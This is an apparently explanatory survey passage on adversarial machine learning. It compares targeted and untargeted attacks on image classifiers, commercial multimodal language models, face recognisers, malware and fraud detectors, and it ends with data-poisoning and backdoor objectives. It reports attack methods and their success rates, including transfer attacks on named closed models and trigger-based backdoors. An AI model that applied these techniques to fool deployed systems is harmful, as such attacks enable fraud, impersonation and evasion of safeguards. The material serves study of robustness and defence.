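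The comparison of goals favours the targeted attack, because its examples changed the pictures more. With four substitutes, the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255, was about 30 for targeted examples and about 17 for untargeted ones. The targeted examples still reached their goal less than half as often. Both average changes exceed what a budget of 16/255 would allow.

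Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they didn't know. Of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For examples computed on four classifiers, the figures were 76% and 18%. The share of mislabelled examples with labels close to the target thus rose from about 4% to 24%, while the error rate rose by only a third.

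Clarifai used its own set of labels, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether its answers were close enough to the target, which is a looser test than an exact label match. For one picture of rosehips, the target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

### What the 2017 competition measured

The best scores in Google Brain's 2017 competition, 0.78 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones, suggest a smaller gap than Liu and colleagues found with one substitute. However, the 0.40 is not purely a measure of transfer to unknown models. The team TsAIL, which won both tracks, reported that its targeted examples did not transfer at all, so it aimed them directly at several widely used public networks. This could work because some defenders had built their entries on such networks. The second-placed defence, for example, added random resizing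 and padding to a public network on TsAIL's list.

Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both attack tracks, held back some networks to test transfer. At a budget of 16/255, his untargeted examples caused errors on 91.7% of the pictures on an ordinary held-back network, and on 62.8% and 58.1% on two networks with adversarial training. He had made the examples more robust by randomly rotating, stretching or tilting the picture during the search. When he used the same method with a target label, success fell sharply even on the networks he was attacking, and the altered pictures mostly received some other wrong label. He concluded that his targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust".

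FatFingers, the third-place team on the targeted track, saw the same pattern in a larger test. It computed targeted examples from 1,000 pictures on single networks and tried them on many others. Kurakin and colleagues report that the examples lowered the other networks' accuracy but hit the target at a rate close to zero.

### Transfer measured input by input

An attacker can't tell from an average transfer rate whether one particular picture will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this matters to anyone who can't risk failing. Their example is a person who wants to pass through an airport without being recognised. Such a person would not accept a disguise with only an 80% chance of success.

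To see how predictable transfer is, researchers trained one substitute network on the MNIST digits and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 pictures. They then trained 100 more networks with the same design and data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. For each of the 100,000 examples, they counted how many of the 100 new networks it fooled.

Untargeted transfer averaged 0.08 and targeted transfer 0.02, so an average example caused an error on 8 of the 100 networks, and 2 of the 100 gave it the same wrong label as the substitute did. These figures are not the shares of pictures that an attacker could use successfully. They are low for networks so alike, probably because the attack stops very close to the edge of the correct class, where a slight shift of that edge undoes the error.

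On CIFAR-10, with 100 pictures and a larger network design, the averages were 0.36 and 0.23. Label agreement was therefore about 25% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10, far higher than in the single-substitute test on Clarifai. Both datasets have only nine wrong labels per picture, and the networks were near copies of each other, so the results are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer to an unfamiliar model with many classes.

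The averages also hide large differences between starting pictures. On MNIST, most pictures gave examples that transferred rarely or never, and none had an average targeted rate above 0.6. Results also depended on the choice of substitute. Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two substitutes that differed only in their random starting numbers. Excluding examples that fooled no network from either substitute, the two sets gave the same result in only 27% of cases for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer.

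Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer poses little threat to real systems. This follows for an attacker who gets one try and would face serious consequences for failing, such as the traveller at the airport, but not for a spammer, who can send thousands of posts and loses almost nothing when a filter blocks one.

An attacker who can query the hidden model can check an example before relying on it, or search without a substitute model. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, describes searches that use only the model's top label. They start with a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants and move it towards the original. An untargeted search can start from any wrongly labelled picture, while a targeted search needs one from the target class. With the same model, original picture and limit on the change, the best untargeted search never needs more queries than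 the best targeted one, because reaching the chosen label also causes an error. The number of queries saved depends on the model. Sun tested a new method on targeted ImageNet attacks because the boundary the search follows is most sharply curved there.

### Features that models share

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, made target labels transfer by choosing a better substitute rather than using several. They computed adversarial examples on a CIFAR-10 network that had been given a little adversarial training, so that it resisted very small changes. Compared with examples from an ordinary substitute, these transferred slightly better in untargeted attacks and far better in targeted ones. The benefit disappeared with too much adversarial training.

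Their explanation is based on features, the patterns in a picture that a network responds to. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns, such as a scrap of texture from a dog's nose, and another network may rely on different scraps. Adversarial training pushes a network towards patterns that survive small changes, such as the shape of the whole dog, which other networks are more likely to use too. An attack that imitates a shared pattern of the target class is therefore more likely to make other networks produce the target label.

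Springer and colleagues tested this by constructing pictures that kept only the features one network used. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of the pictures built from another ordinary network's features and 79.9% of those built from a slightly robust network's features. This fits the two-factor account above. A targeted attack has to supply patterns that the hidden model associates with one other class, whereas an untargeted attack only has to disturb the patterns of the correct class.

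### Commercial models that read images

Since 2025, much of the work on targeted transfer has moved from classifiers to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into features, which a language model uses to write the answer. Companies don't disclose the encoders in their commercial models, so attackers use public ones, such as CLIP, as substitutes. The attacker chooses a target picture instead of a label and alters the original until its features resemble the target's.

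Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, measured targeted and untargeted attacks on the same four commercial models. They used three kinds of encoder as substitutes for these models and limited the perturbation to 16/255. Each model described the original, target and altered pictures in one sentence each, and a separate language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. A targeted attack succeeded if the altered picture's description scored above 0.5 for similarity to the target's, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it scored below 0.5 for similarity to the original's.

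| Model | Targeted, ImageNet | Untargeted, ImageNet | Targeted, Flickr30K | Untargeted, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% | 23.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% | 15.5% | 65.2% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 12.9% | 38.0% |

On the ImageNet pictures, the gap between the untargeted and targeted rates had shrunk to between 11 and 20 percentage points for three of the models. For Claude-3.5, it was still as wide as in some of the older experiments, with an untargeted rate of 66.7% and a targeted rate of 8.2%. A reader who knew only the untargeted rate could have inferred almost nothing about the targeted one.

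Some of the untargeted successes may not be errors. An older attack reached its target on only 0.1% of the pictures, but counted as an untargeted success on 36.1% of them with Claude-3.5 and 5.1% with GPT-5. Two descriptions of the same picture can differ enough to score below 0.5, so a model that varies its wording or emphasis more would look easier to fool.

Targeted and untargeted success rates were both much lower for most models on Flickr30K, a set of photographs captioned by people. There, Li and colleagues compared the model's description with the human captions. They suggest that success fell because each photograph has five captions that emphasise different things. A description is less likely to match such varied captions, which could explain the fall in targeted success but not in untargeted success, which is easier when the description matches the original's captions poorly.

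The targeted results on newer models come from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They ran both their own attack and the one by Li and colleagues on 1,000 pairs of pictures, again with a budget of 16/255. They tested the last three models in the table in August 2026.

| Model | Attack by Li and colleagues | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
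|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The older attack had succeeded on 88% of the pictures with GPT-5 but succeeded on fewer than half with GPT-5's successors. With Claude models, its success rate rose from 8% to more than 60%. The two groups used somewhat different pictures and prompts, so the exact changes are uncertain, but a model family's resistance to targeted transfer clearly doesn't carry over from one version to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar success rates for another attack, 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

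Jia and colleagues match the altered picture to the target as a whole and in its parts. They divide each picture into patches, sort the patches into ten groups and bring the groups' features in the two pictures closer together, giving less weight to groups without a good counterpart. At each step, they also try copies of the altered picture with different brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average across six commercial models. The average was 69.2% without matching the parts and 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes.

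Varied copies helped this attack, whereas random changes ruined Huang's targeted attack in 2017. This may be because Huang's changes moved and distorted the objects in the picture, while the varied copies keep every object in place. The attack also often worked against simple countermeasures, with average success falling to 80.3% when the pictures were compressed as JPEG files and to 60.5% when a filter smoothed each small neighbourhood of pixels.

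### How close the description has to be

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 0–4% that Liu and colleagues found for single substitutes. Their attacks succeeded only if an ImageNet classifier returned one exact label out of 1,000, whereas an attack on a multimodal model succeeds if another model rates the output as similar enough to the target's description. If the target shows a brown dog catching a frisbee on a beach, a description of a dog running across a lawn might well score above 0.5 because the main subject is the same.

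The threshold is high enough that the weakest attacks in both studies reached it on fewer than 1% of the commercial models' pictures. But many of the successes are partial. In the tests of August 2026, the average similarity to the target was 0.54, only slightly above the threshold of 0.5. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold but adds a second measure with three levels of strictness.

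Under the 0.5 rule, an attack can also count as both a targeted success and an untargeted failure, which can't happen with exact labels. For example, if the original and the target both show dogs, the description of the altered picture can score above 0.5 against both.

The right threshold depends on what the attacker needs. Matching the general subject may be enough to get a picture of a weapon past a moderator's software by making it look like a kitchen scene. But if the attacker wants a shopping assistant to read a particular product name, a description of the right kind of product would be useless.

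### From transfer rates to impersonation

The early untargeted results were direct evidence about attackers who want to go unrecognised. If errors transfer between face recognisers as they did between ImageNet classifiers, the dismissed employee could use her own recogniser to design a disguise with a good chance of hiding her from the one at the office door. She might get only one attempt, so she would still face the uncertainty that Katzir and Elovici describe.

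Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples computed on VGG-16 caused errors on 95% of the pictures when tried on GoogLeNet, but only 1% of targeted examples produced the chosen label there. Anyone who used the 95% figure to estimate the risk of impersonation, such as a thief passing as the manager, would have greatly overestimated it. The low targeted rate did not show that impersonation was impossible, however, because using four substitute models in the same study raised the rate to between 11% and 46%.

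After the recent results, it is unsafe to assume that hiding a model's internals protects it against targeted attacks. These results don't measure how often impersonation succeeds, because a description such as "a man in a dark suit" could match the manager's photograph without identifying him. A face recogniser has to choose one identity, so only experiments that score that choice can measure the thief's chance of passing as the manager.

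## Experiments on impersonation, traffic signs, malware and fraud

The image benchmarks use attacker goals that are easy to score on a dataset. Other researchers started with an attacker's purpose, such as theft, fraud or causing a crash, and worked out which errors would serve it. They measured dodging and impersonation separately, and also tested goals other than forcing one chosen label or causing any error.

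### Printed eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues confined their attack to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture. They knew the recogniser's weights and searched for a single colour pattern that would work on several photographs of the wearer, because a face never looks exactly the same in two photographs. They also favoured patterns whose colours changed gradually and could be reproduced by an ordinary printer. They then printed the pattern, cut it out and fixed it to real frames.

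Three people wore such frames in tests of two face recognisers, one that could identify 10 people and one that could identify 143. All six frames designed for dodging prevented correct identification of the wearer in at least 80% of the pictures, and five did so in at least 97%.

The success of impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. In four of the six pairings, the recogniser named the target in about 88% to 100% of the pictures. One of these wearers was a man it identified as the actress Milla Jovovich. In the other two pairings, it named the target in only about 16%. The average, 68%, is far from the rate for any of the six pairs, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular attacker would succeed.

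Both recognisers gave each picture exactly one name, so a successful impersonation always hid the wearer's identity too. Many systems in use instead compare two photographs and decide whether both show the same person.

### Dodging and impersonation in a 2025 contest

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, reports separate results for dodging and impersonation. The organisers computed transfer attacks on a public recogniser and ran them against the systems that teams had submitted. A dodging attack succeeded if the system rejected two photographs of the same person, and an impersonation attack succeeded if it accepted photographs of two different people as a match.

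The organisers used two methods for both goals. PI-FGSM concentrates its changes in small patches, while SI-FGSM computes the gradient over several rescaled copies of the picture. The last column gives the equal error rate without any attack, meaning the error rate when the system is set to reject true matches as often as it accepts false ones.

| System | Dodging, PI-FGSM | Impersonation, PI-FGSM | Dodging, SI-FGSM | Impersonation, SI-FGSM | Error rate without attack |
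|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| SaeidUCC | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Dodging succeeded about twice as often as impersonation against three of the systems. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging did more damage "across all teams", but SaeidUCC's system is an exception. It could barely tell faces apart even before it was attacked, with an error rate of 39%, so most of its false matches under attack probably had little to do with the attack.

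Untargeted success is at least as high as targeted success when both goals are tested on the same inputs. The exception doesn't break this rule, because the dodging test starts from two pictures of one person and the impersonation test from pictures of two people. In this kind of system, a face can also match both its owner and a stranger, so an impersonator doesn't have to stop matching his own pictures.

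Two other methods appeared only in the dodging tests. One laid a grid of black lines over the face and succeeded 54% to 73% of the time, and the other altered the most significant bits of the pixel values and succeeded 82% to almost 100% of the time. Such crude damage can easily prevent a match, but it doesn't make a face resemble a particular other face. Including these two methods makes the overall gap between dodging and impersonation success rates look wider than it is for the methods used in both tests.

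The contest ranked the systems by a single score that combined dodging and impersonation, and Team-Roma won with a recogniser that blurred each picture first. For both goals, Gradient Ascent-0 withstood PI-FGSM better than Team-Roma did, but withstood SI-FGSM less well. The choice between these two systems would therefore depend more on the attacker's method than on the attacker's goal.

### Goals that consist of a set of labels

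In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) show that an attacker may be satisfied with any label from a group. For example, a student who wants to see the class's marks can impersonate the professor or any of the teaching assistants, but gains nothing by impersonating another student. A targeted score covers only one member of the group, and an untargeted score also counts errors that don't help the attacker.

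Their definition covers all three cases. It describes the attacker's goal as a list of acceptable outcomes, each of which is a set of pairs (s, t). In each pair, s is the true class of an input and t is the label that the model has to give it. The test has four steps:

1. The tester draws one or more inputs.
2. The attacker alters them.
3. The tester writes down the true class and the model's label for each altered input.
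4. The attacker wins if every alteration stays within the limit and the resulting set of pairs is on the list.

Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker loses. Different lists give different goals:

| Goal | Outcomes on the list |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | One pair (s, t), for any true class s and any other label t |
| Targeted | One pair (s, t), for any true class s and its one chosen label t |
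| Reading the marks | One pair (s, t), for any student s and any member of staff t |
| Slowing traffic | One pair (s, t), for any speed sign s and any label t that would make a car brake hard at that sign |
| Opening a vault that needs three members of staff | Several pairs, in which burglars pass as three different members of staff |

The vault differs from the other examples because an attacker needs more than one error to open it. Robust accuracy and ordinary attack success rates score each input separately, so neither measures whether the attacker achieves this goal.

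When an attacker needs only one error, the earlier bounds still apply, counting only the labels that serve the attacker's goal. Suppose a burglar has a 2% chance of passing as each of 50 employees. His chance of passing as at least one of them is anywhere from 2% to 100%, or about 64% if the outcomes are independent. A bank that tested impersonation of one randomly chosen employee would report 98% robustness in all of these cases.

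Using photographs of faces, Lin and colleagues enlarged the group of staff from 10 to 50. An attack that tried every member succeeded more often as the group grew, while the success rate of an attack on one randomly chosen member stayed about the same.

### The traffic-sign experiment

In the traffic-sign experiment, the attacker wants cars to slow down so suddenly that the vehicles behind hit them. Lin and colleagues used a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign and let the attacker alter only speed-limit signs and signs that end a restriction. An attack succeeded if the model classified the sign as "stop", "no entry" or "no vehicles", or as a speed limit no higher than half the real one. Three wrong labels therefore counted as a success for a 20 km/h sign, and seven for a 120 km/h sign.

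They trained the recognisers to resist attacks under two limits, one capping the change to each pixel at 8/255 and the other capping the straight-line distance between the original and altered images at 0.5. They mention six network designs but name only five. For each pairing of design and limit, they trained 100 networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They then attacked each network with the automatic version of PGD for 100 steps, trying every useful label in turn.

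The networks' robustness to the traffic attack was only weakly related to their other scores. In each combination, Lin and colleagues calculated its correlation with ordinary accuracy, robustness to untargeted attacks and robustness to targeted attacks. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that one score determines the other exactly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. According to the paper's text, every correlation was between −0.4 and 0.4, although according to the chart's caption this was true only for most combinations. At 0.4, one score accounts for 16% of the variation in the other. Two networks with similar usual scores could therefore differ considerably on the errors that cause crashes.

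These correlations are strong evidence against using robust accuracy to choose among near-identical networks, but weaker evidence about networks that differ a lot. The 100 networks in each comparison shared a design and a training method, so their robust accuracies were close together, which makes even a real relation hard to detect. A network with a robust accuracy of 90% would probably withstand the traffic attack better than one with 10%, and the correlations don't contradict that.

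Compared with an untargeted test, the experiment also restricted both the labels that counted as a success and the signs that the attacker could alter. A network may score differently only because speed signs are easier or harder to disturb than other signs. Reporting untargeted robustness for the speed signs alone would have separated the two effects.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model that sorted short reviews into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". One of the attackers' goals was to make each review look more positive than it was, by any number of classes. Again, the usual targeted and untargeted scores sometimes lay outside the range of scores for the attackers' actual goals.

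### Searching for any useful label

Trying every member of a group takes a long time. With 50 possible victims, Lin and colleagues needed about 14 minutes of computing to attack a batch of 64 faces. They therefore wrote a loss that covers the whole group at once. Apart from a tiny constant that settles ties, it is

Σ max(0, z(i) − max z(t)),

where z is the model's score for a label, the sum runs over all labels i outside the group, and the inner maximum runs over all labels t inside it. Each outsider contributes the amount by which it leads the best-placed member of the group. When the sum reaches zero, no outsider is ahead, and the model returns a member's label.

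A search with this loss took 15 seconds for the same batch. It always succeeded more often than an attack on one random member, but on faces its success rate ranged from 0.30 to 1.21 times that of the exhaustive search. A tester who used only the quick search could miss more than two-thirds of the successful attacks and overestimate the model's robustness.

Burglars who try to open a vault by impersonating employees may set off an alarm after a few failed attempts. Lin and colleagues tested ways to estimate beforehand which burglar could most easily pass as which employee. One estimate used attacks on other photographs of the same people, and another used the gap between the employee's score and the leading score before or after a single step of the attack. Burglars who started with the most promising pairs needed between 12% and 49% as many attempts as those who chose pairs at random. On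 a stand-in for a much larger system, the figure was below 10%. Sharif and colleagues had already seen with six pairs that some impersonations are far easier than others, and an attacker who can choose among pairs can use these estimates to try the easier ones first.

### Training against one goal

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to label every altered picture correctly. A bank needs less than this, because the vault stays shut if the camera mistakes one burglar for another. Lin and colleagues therefore penalised the model on altered pictures of burglars only when it gave a member of staff a higher score than everyone outside the staff. They still trained it to recognise everyone correctly in unaltered pictures.

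A model could pass such a test by never recognising any member of staff, just as a sign recogniser could avoid false stops by never outputting "stop". To guard against this, the researchers also measured accuracy on genuine pictures of the people the burglars might impersonate.

Each of the test's four runs used five burglars and five staff members drawn at random from a set of 60 public figures. The burglars wore digital versions of the painted frames and had to pass as three different staff members. The table shows the share of attempts that failed when one burglar was allowed to pose as several staff members.

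| Draw | Existing adversarial training | The same with one more round | Training against this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 31% | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 55% | 97% |
| 4 | 73% | 68% | 84% |

Lin and colleagues report a gain of "up to 3.52 times", which comes from the first draw. In the fourth draw, robustness rose only from 73% to 84%. The second column is the fairer comparison because their new method had one more round of training than the model in the first column. In that comparison, the largest gain is slightly less than threefold. When each burglar could pose as only one employee, the new method still did best in every draw, but the existing model stopped at least 72% of attempts in three of the four.

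The first column may matter more than the gain. In it, a single model with 45% robust accuracy against untargeted attacks with the frames stopped between 25% and 84% of the break-ins, depending on who the burglars and the staff were.

The new training has drawbacks that the burglary test can't measure. It allows the model to confuse outsiders with one another, so it doesn't protect against a wanted person whose only goal is for the camera to mistake him for someone else. The bank also has to know in advance whom to treat as a possible burglar, and has to retrain the model when the groups change.

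In all these experiments, the attackers knew the model's weights. The face dataset had only 60 people, and Lin and colleagues couldn't train a robust recogniser for many more, so they used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as substitute identities. Those classes include goldfish and fire engines, which differ far more than two human faces do. The experiments support the claim that the attacker's group of labels changes the score, but they can't show how often burglars would get past the camera of a real bank with thousands of employees.

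### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Defining the attacker's goal as a group of labels divides errors into those that are useful to the attacker and those that are not. But errors often differ in how much harm they do. Reading a stop sign as "speed limit", for example, can do more harm than reading it as "give way". In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2019) let the designer fill in a table that rates the harm of each error, for every pair of true class and wrong label, with zero for harmless errors.

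If every error has a cost of 1, the table describes ordinary untargeted robustness. If only errors that lead to one label have a cost, it describes a targeted goal. If errors that lead to any label in a group each have a cost of 1, it describes the goal of causing any label in that group. The table can't describe the vault example, because it assigns a cost to each error separately and the burglars need three errors together.

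Weighting errors by their harm can reverse a ranking based on robust accuracy. In the earlier example of two sign recognisers, an attacker could make model A read 300 stop signs as "speed limit" and could cause only some other error on a further 100. For model B, the numbers were 50 and 550. Suppose the other errors were all "give way", and that each "give way" error has a harm of 1 and each "speed limit" error a harm of 100. An attacker who maximises harm then causes a total of 300 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 30,100 with model A and 50 × 100 + 550 × 1 = 5,550 with model B. Model A has the higher robust accuracy, but its total harm is more than five times that of model B.

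Zhang and Evans also used the costs in training. They started from a method that can prove, for some pictures, that no alteration within the budget will produce a wrong label, and changed its objective to give costly errors more weight. On simple networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the costly errors that the method couldn't rule out, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. They assumed the costs in these tests, because confusing two digits or two animals has no fixed cost, and a carmaker or a bank would have to supply real ones.

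### Missed malware and false alarms

A malware detector gives only two answers, but each kind of error serves a different attacker. A malware author wants the detector to pass a malicious program, while a saboteur wants the detector to block harmless ones.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and classifies all of them correctly. If a malware author gets 90 of the malicious files through, accuracy falls to 99.1%. If a saboteur instead makes the detector block 900 harmless files, accuracy falls to 91%. Accuracy drops ten times as much in the second attack, even though the first defeats the detector almost completely.

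The labels "targeted" and "untargeted" don't show whether an attack gets something harmful accepted or causes false alarms. In the tables of attacks on tabular data that Dyrmishi and colleagues compiled, an attack that changes the features of phishing pages to harmless values is labelled targeted. An attack that moves malicious network traffic towards the average of harmless traffic is labelled untargeted, although both attacks try to get something harmful accepted. The tables also label all seven listed attacks on financial models, such as fraud detectors and credit scoring, as untargeted, so readers have to check each paper to learn whether the attack hides fraud or causes false alarms.

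### Disguising program code

Security software can also look for known code inside a program. Binary similarity systems compare two functions (short pieces of compiled code) and score from 0 to 1 how likely they are to come from the same source code. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, point out that attackers may want to raise or lower this score. Someone who has copied a competitor's code wants it to look unlike the original, which is the software version of dodging. Impersonation is the goal when someone hiding malicious code wants it to look like a particular harmless function on an approved list.

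In both attacks, the altered function had to behave exactly as it did before. Capozzi and colleagues added instructions in branches that the program never runs, up to 60 instructions in 20 places. The attacker could query the system but not see inside it. At each step, the attack tried many instructions and usually kept the one that moved the score furthest toward the attacker's goal.

They tested 500 functions, and for impersonation they paired each with a randomly chosen target. The instruction counts are averages over the successful attacks.

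| System | Success, impersonation | Success, dodging | Instructions added, impersonation | Instructions added, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 27.5% | 53.9% | 44.02 | 11.35 |
| GMN | 59.7% | 91.6% | 28.13 | 4.14 |
| SAFE | 60.7% | 90.6% | 25.22 | 7.64 |

Impersonation took between three and seven times as many added instructions as dodging and succeeded less often. However, impersonation required a similarity of at least 0.80 to the target, while dodging required a similarity of at most 0.50 to the original. Capozzi and colleagues chose these thresholds because similarity averaged 0.79 between functions from the same source and 0.37 between unrelated functions. A stricter limit for dodging would have narrowed the gap between the two attacks.

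A dodging attack starts at a similarity of 1, because the unmodified function is identical to itself, whereas an impersonation attack starts at whatever similarity the two functions already have. On Gemini, the successful impersonations closed only 27% of the distance to a perfect match on average, which suggests that they mostly involved functions that already looked fairly alike. They still needed about 44 instructions.

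As with faces, success depended on the pair. When Capozzi and colleagues matched functions of similar length, the success rate of impersonation against SAFE rose from 61% to 83%, but it fell slightly against the other two systems. A real attacker could choose any approved function as a model and would look for the easiest, so a test with one random target per function probably understates the danger. Such an attacker would accept any label in a group, as in the vault and traffic examples.

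Dodging succeeded more often than impersonation even when attackers had full knowledge of the system, but the size of the gap varied. In white-box attacks with 20 places to add code, impersonation succeeded in 22% of cases against SAFE and dodging in 87%. Against Gemini, the figures were 32% and 40%.

### Fraud and credit

Attackers can change only some fields of the records that a fraud detector checks, and only to valid values. For example, they can't submit a card as both Visa and Mastercard, or edit the bank's own files. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such restrictions change the result. Their benchmark covers two datasets of card and online payments, one of simulated card payments and one of loans, where the model predicts default instead of fraud.

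They compared several ways of running the same attack. The unrestricted version changes any field within the budget. A second version runs the same attack and then throws away all records that break a rule. A third repairs each record during the search. For loans, this means recalculating the monthly instalment after every step as

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1),

where L is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. The last version makes the same repairs but also leaves alone every field that a borrower or a customer couldn't influence, such as the records of a credit bureau.

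The table shows how many valid records changed the decision of a neural network, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attacker who kept records valid from the start could change about one in ten of the loan model's decisions on a test set of roughly 26,800 records. A bank that only discarded invalid records after the attack would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly safe.

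For loans, limiting the attacker to the borrower's own fields raised the number of valid records that changed the model's decision. The third version repaired only the instalment, so about a quarter of the records that changed the decision still broke some other rule. The total number of changed decisions, valid or not, was nearly the same with and without this restriction. The borrower's own fields were evidently enough to mislead the model, and leaving the others unchanged kept the records valid. For online payments, the model relied more on fields that the attacker couldn't change, and the number of valid records that changed the decision fell sharply.

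FraudBench is much more realistic than earlier tests about what an attacker can change, but less specific about the attacker's goal. Zeng and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's decision. This includes making fraud pass as legitimate and making the model flag legitimate payments as fraud. It would also include correcting a mistake, by making the model flag a fraudulent payment it had wrongly passed, although an attack designed to cause errors should rarely do this.

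For the simulated card payments, the published count doesn't show how many of the 13 changed decisions were missed frauds and how many were false alarms. The test set holds about 25,900 payments, of which roughly 156 are fraudulent. If all 13 were missed frauds, the attacker got 8% of the fraud through. If all were false alarms, the attacker got no fraud through and disrupted about one honest payment in 2,000.

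The benchmark's main score has the same gap. It measures how well the model ranks fraudulent records above legitimate ones, averaged over all alarm thresholds. It falls if frauds move down the ranking or legitimate payments move up. It can also fall when no decisions change, as it did on the real card payments, where the unrestricted attack lowered it from 0.683 to 0.598. That test set contained only about ten frauds, so its scores varied widely between runs.

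Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't represent money. They let each field move by a tenth of its usual spread, whatever that costs the attacker. A thief who gets a €5,000 payment accepted only by cutting it to €50 has evaded the detector but lost most of the profit. To measure what fraudsters want, a test would have to start from fraudulent records alone, count those the model accepts and add up the money they bring in.

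He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) explicitly chose the untargeted goal for *TabAttackBench*, their benchmark of five attacks on eleven tabular datasets. They reason that untargeted attacks take less computation and that any error can disrupt a working system. In their example, a lender's model sorts borrowers by risk, and an attack succeeds if the model classifies a "low-risk" borrower as "medium" or "high".

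A loan applicant wants to move to a lower risk class and will usually accept any improvement, while a rival who wants the lender to lose good customers may want those customers moved to a higher one. Both goals have a direction, like the attempts to make reviews look more positive in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. With three risk classes, a "medium" borrower could be mislabeled as "low" risk, which helps the borrower, or as "high" risk, which hurts, and He and colleagues would score both errors the same.

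## Training-data poisoning experiments

An attacker who alters inputs can make one change to a stop sign and a different one to a speed-limit sign. A poisoner must choose a single set of poisoned examples, and the model trained on them is used on every input. As a result, lowering a neural network's accuracy on all inputs seems to be harder than forcing one chosen error.

### Three goals and how attackers pursue them

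Researchers usually study three goals of poisoning attacks. For example, if a camera identified employees at an office door, an indiscriminate attack would make it misidentify everybody, a sample-specific attack would make it misidentify one employee, and a backdoor attack would make it identify anyone wearing a certain badge as the manager but otherwise work as usual.

Let P be the poisoned examples and w(P) the weights that result from training on P together with the clean data. L(x, k; w) is the loss on label k, defined earlier, for a model with weights w. The three objectives are then:

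indiscriminate: max over P of the average of L(x, y; w(P)) over ordinary inputs x

sample-specific: min over P of L(x\*, t; w(P)) for a chosen input x\*

backdoor: min over P of the average of L(x + trigger, t; w(P)) + L(x, y; w(P)) over ordinary inputs x

The second term of the backdoor objective keeps the model accurate when the trigger is absent. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), includes a similar term in the sample-specific objective, because the attacker usually wants the model to behave normally on other inputs. An attacker who accepts any wrong label for x\* would maximise L(x\*, y; w(P)) instead.

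These problems are hard to solve exactly, because w(P) is the result of training. The attacker would have to retrain the model to test each new set of poisoned examples, so most methods use a shortcut.

One shortcut for sample-specific attacks is called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a model to read one particular photograph z of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attacker takes a training photograph x of a speed-limit sign and looks for a faint alteration δ that minimises

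‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²,

where φ(x) stands for the features that the network computes from a picture. The altered photograph still looks like a speed-limit sign and has the correct label, but its features nearly match those of the stop sign. A final layer trained on it learns to label such features "speed limit", and gives the stop sign the same label.

In the simplest backdoor attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures and changes their labels to the target label t, which requires no search. The model learns to associate the trigger with t.

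### Why one error can be easier than many

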